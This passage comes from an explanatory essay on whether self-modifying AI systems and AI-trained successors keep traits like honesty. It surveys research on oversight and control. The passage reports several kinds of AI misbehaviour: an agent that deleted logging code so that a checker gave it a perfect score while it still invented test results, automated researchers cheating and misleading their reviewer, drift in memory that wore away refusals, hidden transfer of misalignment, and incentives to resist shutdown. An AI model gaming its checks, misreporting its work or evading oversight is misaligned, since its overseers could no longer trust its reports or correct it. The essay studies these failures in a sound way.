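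One disagreement is over whether the 1% risk at each rewrite is independent of the others. The 1% might instead be the chance that the seed's method of checking successors has a single flaw, which either ruins the first rewrite or never matters. The trait would then have a 99% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites, or a million. But shared flaws also make repair harder, because a system that inspects new versions will miss the losses it needs to catch if it has the same blind spot as the system that wrote them.

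The other disagreement is over who would repair the system. People could if they noticed the loss, but they might not notice it in a system that rewrites itself. An earlier version of the system could, though it would be inspecting something more capable than itself. The system could repair itself only if it still wanted to be honest. Omohundro's argument now works against the designers, because a system with a new goal has the same reason to protect it as it had to protect the old one. Repair would then depend on corrigibility, the system's disposition to let people correct it, which the same rewrite may have removed.

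### Competition among variants

This section has so far considered only one line of descent, in which each version replaces the last. If many variants exist at once and some spread faster than others, the typical system can change even though no system changes its goals. Suppose honest systems outnumber dishonest ones by a thousand to one, but in every generation people make 10% more copies of each dishonest system than of each honest one, perhaps because it is better at selling things. Since 1.1^73 is about 1,050, the dishonest systems will outnumber the honest ones after 73 generations. After another 73, they will outnumber them by about a thousand to one.

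Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces will select for AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Menezes claims more broadly that any process of evolution ultimately selects only for persistence, so nobody can control a superintelligence that is part of one. He adds that a designed superintelligence might start such a process itself before it edits its own goal.

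Selection requires variants to differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates. Goal stability would weaken selection, because systems that copy their goals exactly leave few differences to select between. A single seed with no rivals, which was Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001, might avoid selection entirely. Variants that persist also don't always do so at people's expense. Wheat and dogs spread because people found them useful or liked them, and the silver foxes in Novosibirsk became tame because people let only the tame ones breed. The traits that selection favours depend on who decides which variants to copy and what that person can observe.

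A company with no competitors can still create this kind of competition among versions of its own system. If the system produces a hundred variants of itself and keeps the one that solves the most problems, it selects for problem-solving and anything else that raises the score. If the company adds a test for honesty, it will select for variants that pass. Some of those will be honest, but others may only have learned to recognise the test.

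## What happens to traits when real AI systems modify themselves or train successors?

Nobody has measured how often a self-improving AI loses a trait, because no AI has yet rewritten itself a hundred times without help. But AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, and researchers have let smaller systems change their own code, memories and training data. Some of these systems lost traits, and some of the losses were much easier to notice than others.

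### How much of its successor an AI builds

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

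People still choose the goals, and Anthropic reports that Claude is much weaker at this. The company looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. The best model of April 2026 suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next move had been a good one, the models did better only about 20% of the time. (Another copy of Claude was the judge.)

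In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the share as about 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic relied on Claude to make the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude graded the degree of automation.

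This work does not necessarily make AI improve faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress in which automation plays a substantial part. In August, the company had not found such a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2" and reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025.

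The evidence since then points the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

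Outsiders can check very little of this. Almost all the data come from Anthropic, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. People still direct the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

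Claude does not yet rewrite itself in the way the pessimist imagines. People decide how to train each new model and can give it its character afresh, so honesty doesn't have to survive from one version to the next without help. As long as people make these decisions, Claude differs greatly from the seed AI, and the premise about rewriting applies to it only weakly.

The other half of that premise, that designers cannot follow the rewrites, has more support. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. When Anthropic tested it on old code, the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot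 site.

The monitoring of Claude's work shows a similar pattern. According to IT之家, one system checks what Claude agents are about to do. In August, it blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 actions across more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for another look. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer, so people depend on an automated ranking to send them the right ones.

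Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It has not published a measurement of this. Better evidence about what happens to traits comes from experiments on smaller systems, where researchers can compare a system before and after it changes itself. None of these systems is close to superintelligence, and most can change only part of themselves.

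### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats four steps:

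1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent studies the record of its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second test, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to try several solutions and pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents that made the changes from improving, progress soon slowed.

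One trait, the ability to edit code, survived in every agent that the system kept, because step 4 removed agents without it. Step 4 was outside the code that the agents could rewrite. Yampolskiy thought a self-improving system might need an unchanging part like this, and here it worked. Designers could preserve honesty in the same way if they had an equally good test for it.

Another experiment shows how much depends on that condition. The language model sometimes claimed to have tested its code when it had not, and invented a log of the results. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this problem, using a scoring program that checked the agent's logs for certain markers related to tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The scoring program could no longer detect invented results, but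 the agent was still producing them. The imaginary seed AI's honesty rule failed in much the same way when the tenth version stopped marking its records as true or false.

This supports the claim that rewriting can raise a trait's score without improving the trait. But it is evidence against the claim that people cannot follow the rewrites. The archive kept every change, so the researchers could read what the agent had done, see the trick and go back to an earlier version. This was easier because each run produced only 80 agents, all written in an ordinary programming language. The researchers also warned that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to interpret.

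Some other systems can alter more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to make changes. The more of that procedure a system can edit, the less its makers can rely on a fixed filter like step 4.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine may help designers more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which came before it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the newer machine decides which agent to develop further by using a measure based on a whole family of agents. Designers could measure honesty across a family in the same way, since an honest version may still write a dishonest successor.

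### Losing a trait without retraining

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the program around its language model but not the model itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that an agent can lose traits its model got from training even when the model stays the same. They studied four things that can change as an agent improves through experience: the model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools, and the order in which it does its work.

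In one experiment, a coding agent kept notes on how it had solved programming tasks and consulted them on later ones. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and fulfilled 0.6%. With notes, it refused 54.4%, fulfilled 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining 25%. The model's weights did not change. A likely reason for the shift is that the notes described ways of finishing tasks, and an agent that imitates them tends to finish the next task too, whatever it is.

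An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about what people want from its memory. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them, because its records showed that refunds led to high ratings. Nobody had changed its instructions, and its work would have looked better than before to anyone who saw only the ratings.

Tools created a different problem, because an agent may write one for a harmless purpose and later reuse it where it does damage. Suppose an agent writes a program that shares a poster by creating a public link. If it later uses the program to send a colleague the company's accounts, anyone with the link can read them. Each step looks sensible, and a reviewer who approved the tool when the agent wrote it would have seen nothing wrong.

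These results support the claim that a trait lasts only if the changes preserve it. They also extend it, because designers have to watch everything that affects the agent's behaviour, not just the model. But people could easily have detected the change in the coding agent by testing it with ten such requests, since an agent that refuses only 54.4% of them has about a 0.2% chance of refusing all ten.

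They could also have reversed it by deleting the notes, but the agent would have lost whatever it had learned from them. A reminder that the notes were for reference and were not rules restored some but not all of the refusals. The same notes that gave the agent a useful skill also made it less cautious, so a company that wanted to keep the skill would have a reason to accept some loss of caution.

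Most of these comparisons are of the same agent before and after its changes, so they cannot show whether the loss would continue over a hundred more rounds, level off or reverse. The experiment with the notes also measured refusals, which are easier to count than honesty.

### Societies of agents that learn only from each other

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), named after a social network for AI agents, argues that the loss must continue under certain conditions. Using a theoretical argument and experiments, it concludes that a society of agents cannot have continuous self-improvement, complete isolation from the outside, and unchanging safety all at once.

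The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If somebody tosses a fair coin and writes down the result correctly, the note contains one bit of information about the toss. If the note is sometimes wrong, it contains less. A standard theorem called the data-processing inequality covers what happens when people copy from copies. If Y depends on X, and somebody makes Z using only Y, then

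I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. A photocopy of a photocopy cannot be clearer than the first photocopy.

Let X be human values, Y the current generation of agents and Z the next. If each generation learns only from the one before, it cannot have more information about human values than its predecessor, so later generations cannot recover what earlier ones lost.

But the inequality also allows the information to stay the same. A society could improve its programming while copying its safety rules exactly, as computers copy files. Proving that the information must decline requires assuming that self-improvement also disturbs the rules. The rate of decline then depends on how carefully the agents copy them.

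Suppose that the agents pass on a single yes-or-no rule, and that each generation has a 1% chance of reversing it. After *n* generations, the chance that the rule is the wrong way round is

(1 − 0.98^n)/2.

After a hundred generations that is about 43%, so the agents know almost nothing about the original rule. But if they keep three copies, which go wrong independently, and let the majority correct the odd one out in every generation, the chance after a hundred generations is only about 3%. Isolated agents can therefore repair damage for a long time, as long as most of the copies do not go wrong together. (Agents that all run on the same model might well make the same mistake.)

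A society of agents could also preserve a perfect account of human values but stop acting on it. That trait would be lost, but there would be no loss under the theorem because it only covers information about values.

The result supports the rewriting premise for a society of agents that nobody watches. It supports the premise much less when people are involved, because a company that keeps the original rules and tests each generation against them ends the agents' isolation. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* itself recommends outside feedback and structured oversight. Whether people could reverse the decline would depend on how early they noticed it and whether the agents still accepted correction.

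### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company that watches closely may still miss a trait if the training data show no sign of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers it produced. The lists contained no words, but after training the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

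*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives another example, in which the teacher was obsessed with cats. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", so it had picked up a style of speaking as well as an answer.

Harmful traits could be passed on as well as harmless tastes. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of unrelated questions. Other language models could not reliably find the hidden trait in the data when asked to look for it.

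Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Its main idea takes only a few lines:

1. The teacher and the student start with the same weights. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait.
2. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly J*d*.
3. One small step of training the student to imitate those outputs changes its weights by *s* = αJᵀJ*d*, where α is a small positive number.
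4. To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. This gives *s* · *d* = α|J*d*|², which is never negative.

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ in a way it can learn from. This holds whatever the data is about. But the last step works only if the table J is the same for both models, and it is the same only because they started with the same weights. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that the trait usually did not pass between models of different kinds.

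Other researchers have found the effect in small open models, but they disagree about how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of retraining that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. It adds that OpenAI does not disclose how it retrains the models that showed the effect most reliably. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier without it. But the theorem covers only one small training step, so it cannot be used to predict how strong the effect will be after a large language model has been fully trained. If LoRA is responsible for the effect in large language models, companies could avoid the problem by retraining in another way.

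Of all these experiments, this one gives the most support to the claim that designers cannot follow the changes. A person could read every number in the training data and find nothing about owls. Companies often train models on text that earlier models wrote, so traits could realistically pass between models this way. Designers could still discover the trait by testing the student, but only if they tested for the right thing. A preference for owls is easier to test for than a tendency to deceive in rare circumstances. If they found the trait, they could go back to the student's original weights or use a teacher from a different family of models.

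The same effect could preserve traits that designers want. An honest model that writes its successor's training data may pass on some of its honesty without anyone intending it, if the successor starts from the same weights. A successor with a different design would probably not inherit good or bad traits this way.

### What a model can report about its own workings

A self-improving AI that checks its own rewrites might have an advantage over people if it could notice a change from the inside. Jack Lindsey tested for this ability at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to a model's activations, told the model that somebody might have injected a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. Because he knew what he had added, he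 could check the model's answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the right strength into the right part of the network. In control trials, where Lindsey injected nothing, it almost never claimed to notice anything. It sometimes reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

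An alarm like this is useful, but its silence is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose the chance of tampering is 50%, and the model notices one case in five and never gives a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of tampering falls only from 50% to 44%, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) is about 0.44. A system that approved its own rewrites because it detected no change in itself would be making a serious mistake.

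The control trials are needed because a model might say yes just to please the person asking. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, the prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought. The study judges separately whether the model noticed something and whether it could name the concept. A model that always said yes would do well on the first question in the injection trials, but it would also report injected thoughts in the control trials, where there were none.

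Even when a model correctly detects an injected concept, the rest of its account may not be reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 described one such concept as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that such details may be embellishments encouraged by the wording of the question. Similarly, an earlier Claude model said it had added two numbers by carrying the one when it had used another method.

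Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes gave a reason for choosing it. The model was apparently consulting some internal record of what it had intended, which Lindsey had altered. A rewrite that changed a system's intentions could likewise leave it convinced that it had always had the new ones.

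These findings lend some support to the rewriting premise, because they suggest that a model may fail to notice changes that people can easily detect or undo. But the people here had made the changes themselves and knew exactly what to remove. The injections were also artificial, and nobody has shown that a model would notice a gradual change in its own honesty at the same rate.

A self-improving AI could compare its answers before and after each rewrite, or examine its weights with interpretability tools, instead of relying on introspection. It would then depend on the quality of those tests and tools, as people do now, though it might learn to build better ones.

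## Can the right traits be reached indirectly?

The pessimist's conclusion applies only to traits that designers choose and install themselves. A company that could not define honesty might have its seed AI work out what honesty requires, make the system accept correction, or use each version to help people check the next. Each of these plans requires some understanding, though less than direct shaping does.

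### Leaving the AI to work out what people want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that an AI should act on the volition of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree.

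In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the general approach indirect normativity. Designers give the AI a method for finding the right standard instead of the standard itself, because a superintelligence should be better than they are at finding it. Yudkowsky's proposal is one version. In another, designers tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to discover what that is.

This approach might have helped the imaginary company whose honesty rule stopped working when the tenth version changed how it kept records. An AI trying to do what its makers would want could have noticed that they cared about whether it misled them, not how it marked its records, and replaced the rule. The makers would not have needed to put their standard of honesty into words, so the self-knowledge premise would have mattered much less.

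The designers would still have had to write the procedure that turns facts about people into a conclusion about what those people would want. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a program such a procedure does not make it one. His example was a program that models Fred as a potted plant and infers his wishes from how the leaves wave. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can determine the right procedure from Fred's behaviour alone, so the designers have to supply some assumptions. Yudkowsky thought a few mistakes would be tolerable, because the first procedure could work out which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself. But it would already have to be good enough to answer that question.

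It would also be hard to check the result. Yudkowsky sorted volitions by their distance from what a person wants now. Fred would readily agree with a nearby volition once somebody explained it, but he would find a distant one incomprehensible, so he could not tell whether the AI had understood him deeply or made a mistake. Yudkowsky's partial solution was for the AI to act on distant volitions more readily when they rule something out than when they require it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake.

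He added that when the answers become too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. This is a sensible precaution for when the procedure gives no clear answer, but it does not protect against a faulty procedure that gives a clear, wrong answer.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea: it is extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge. The second problem seems less serious for honesty than for many other values. People might never agree about white lies but still agree that an AI should not lie to its owners about whether it is safe.

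The premise that the AI rewrites itself is a bigger obstacle, since the AI has to keep caring what people would want. Yudkowsky listed preserving a goal through self-modification as one of the technical problems to solve first, and in 2004 he thought it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint." In 2013, he and Herreshoff described the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for this.

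### Accepting correction

Designers who expect to make mistakes could concentrate on one trait that would let them fix the others. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. The paper studies a very simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the AI must want to keep the button working even when it can rewrite itself, and it must not want to prevent people from pressing the button or to cause them to press it.

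All of these conditions are difficult to meet at once. Suppose an AI expects 10 points from its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and gets 1 point for shutting down if somebody does. It can gain 9 points by making sure nobody presses it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20 points, the AI can gain 10 by provoking somebody into pressing it.

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution called utility indifference. When somebody presses the button, the AI receives an extra reward that brings its total to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. Here the extra reward is 9 points, so the AI gets 10 either way and has no reason to interfere.

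But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is designing a successor that would run slightly faster without the code for the button, and so earn 10.1 points instead of 10. If nobody presses the button, the AI gains the extra 0.1. If somebody presses it and the successor ignores them, the compensation rises to include the extra 0.1, and the AI still gets 10.1. So it leaves the code out, and the trait disappears at the first rewrite. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, says that nobody had yet shown any of the proposals to meet all the requirements and that the problem was "wide-open".

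*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) suggests building systems whose goal is to shut down. Omohundro's argument that an AI would protect its goal might then help the designers, because that goal is shutdown. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that designers can overcome this.

Corrigibility lets designers start with an imperfect idea of honesty, because they can improve it later. They also do not have to predict what the system will do, provided they can see that something has gone wrong in time to stop it. This requires much less than full understanding, but corrigibility is itself difficult to define. A corrigible AI has to tell people enough to let them decide whether to stop it, without manipulating their decision. The difference between informing and manipulating somebody is part of what people mean by honesty,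 so designers cannot fully define corrigibility while postponing the question of what honesty means.

### Overseers weaker than the systems they watch

Another approach is to get help with the checking. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in a false answer, but an opponent as capable as the system defending it could point it out. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers, as a stand-in for people training a system more capable than themselves. They found that the strong model often did better than the weak one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a later experiment with weak language models as judges of strong ones, in which oversight worked in some conditions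 but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly it breaks down. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to prevent it. For each game they gave every model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as the system under oversight, and compared these with the model's general ability. (They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.) They then fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

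| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Join other villagers in finding the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that somebody has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing. The lowest figures are close to the 9% that a weaker chess player could expect at the same gap. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

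In the same experiments, however, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's in Debate, Mafia and Wargames. Backdoor Code was the exception, but the more capable attackers succeeded mostly by writing backdoors that worked, not by hiding them better. These results come from simplified games in which the researchers told models to cheat and other models acted as overseers. Engels and colleagues admit that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

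### Chains of overseers

If the gap is too wide for one overseer, people could try to cross it in steps. They would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to check a more capable one, and so on. This might avoid the superintelligence premise, since no overseer would have to understand a system far beyond its own ability. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain helps.

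Take the simple case in which skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Let the final system be 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and suppose that when the two sides are equally capable, the overseer has an advantage of A points. In a chain of *n* equal steps, each overseer faces an opponent that is 800/*n* − A points better at the game. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is

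P = [1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − A)/400))]^n.

For an advantage of 400 points and for no advantage, this gives:

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Without it, every extra step makes matters worse, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. Adding steps therefore cannot fix an oversight method that fails when the overseer and the system it oversees are equally capable. The percentages Engels and colleagues estimated for the four games are already based on the best number of steps.

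The games tested only single steps, and the results for chains were calculated from the fitted lines. The calculation treats the steps as independent, so it leaves out any blind spot that one overseer passes on to the next. It also assumes that once a system has lost the game, people can trust it to oversee the next system. But catching a system in one lie doesn't make it honest. People would still have to do that, so the rewriting premise applies at every link of the chain.

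### AI systems that do alignment research

People could also use AI systems to find better ways to make other systems honest. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods of weak-to-strong training. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this work to ten kinds of bad behaviour.

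For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before it could see any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several safety tests, and shared them with the other agents.

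Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed. If a model was honest on 60% of questions and training raised this to 90%, the method closed 75% of the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. The best methods achieved these results:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
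|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
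| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents did not know about. The methods the researchers selected for further trials still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

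The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, while the agents closed 67%. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that fast trial and error beats a single good guess, but it is weak evidence about who understands the problem better.

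Another experiment came closer to the plan of using each generation to improve the next. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the same audit was both Sonnet 5's target and the measure of its success.

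A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by describing a forbidden plan in innocent terms. None of the winning methods came from the 39 attempts. The monitor was also an AI system, so it may have missed some cheating.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the same findings more cautiously in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They leave "Reliably" out of this version's title and say that the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities. In both versions, the agents' success depended on people having already identified the failures and built tests for them. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which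 is what the rewriting premise concerns.

### Judging work that people could not have done

People often judge work they could not have produced. A town council that cannot design a bridge can have engineers drive loaded lorries across it before it opens. Machine-checked proofs let mathematicians accept theorems they could not have proved. The automated researchers' methods also passed a test that was fair because people had kept some of the questions secret.

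These methods were not especially hard to understand either. For sycophancy, 98% of them followed an approach human researchers had published in 2023. An AI's argument that its successor is safe would be harder to understand if it rested on grounds nobody had thought of before.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why people may judge such arguments badly. The researchers distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. Judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new system is safe is a fuzzy task. People can't do it by giving the system a chance to cause serious harm and seeing what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much those prove.

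This can go wrong even if the AI isn't plotting against anyone. If designers train it on human approval, it learns to avoid mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Some will also be unlike the mistakes people make. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for secret scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the system taking the test can see the name.

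The evidence can also be misleading when every study is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous trait. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the trait. Then the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%, and an eleventh study based on the same theory would not reduce it below 10%.

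Debate might help, because one AI could point out the shared theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those may be just as fuzzy, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

They do not claim that the problem is insoluble. They suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, and measuring how much an AI's help improves the non-experts' judgement. The results would provide evidence on whether people can evaluate work beyond their own ability, but would not show whether the method works when no expert can check the result.

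### Raising human intelligence as well

Cortese's plan would prevent a gap from opening between people and the AI. The seed AI would improve itself in small increments. After each one, it would have to devise a test of whether people are about as intelligent as it now is, then use technology to raise their intelligence until they pass. It could take the next step only after that. There would be no superintelligence in the relative sense, because people and the AI would have improved together.

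If this worked, it would undermine the superintelligence premise. But equally intelligent people deceive one another, so equality would not guarantee honesty or make the AI's goals visible. Cortese also expects the AI to find self-improvement much easier than people do, since it can edit itself like a file, whereas people would have to rebuild their nervous systems. He answers that people could gradually replace their brains with software. They would then be self-modifying systems too, and would have to worry about whether their own values would last.

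A more basic weakness is that the seed has to keep the rule of waiting for people after every increment. This requires a goal that never decays as the AI rewrites itself, although Cortese says the plan avoids the need for such a goal. The seed also has a strong reason to drop the rule, because waiting slows progress on its other goals. And since it designs the test, it could make the test easier. The rule also fits badly with Cortese's moral objection to fixing the values of a self-modifying agent. People could enforce the rule from outside by refusing to run the next version until they had caught up, but that would rely on their own willingness to wait.

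### Not building it

If waiting is the part of the plan that works, people could wait without building the seed. Yampolskiy and MIRI both argue against building a self-improving superintelligence, but they disagree about what makes it dangerous.

Yampolskiy thinks complete safety is impossible and counts anything less as failure, so for him no amount of further research would make it right to go ahead. He quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, considered it more likely that a solution exists but people will fail to find it in time. That view is a reason to stop only until researchers have the mature theory that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

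In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) starts close to the pessimist's argument, asking how people could control what they "can neither understand nor predict". He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. Like MIRI, he allows that people might go further once they have the necessary science and institutions.

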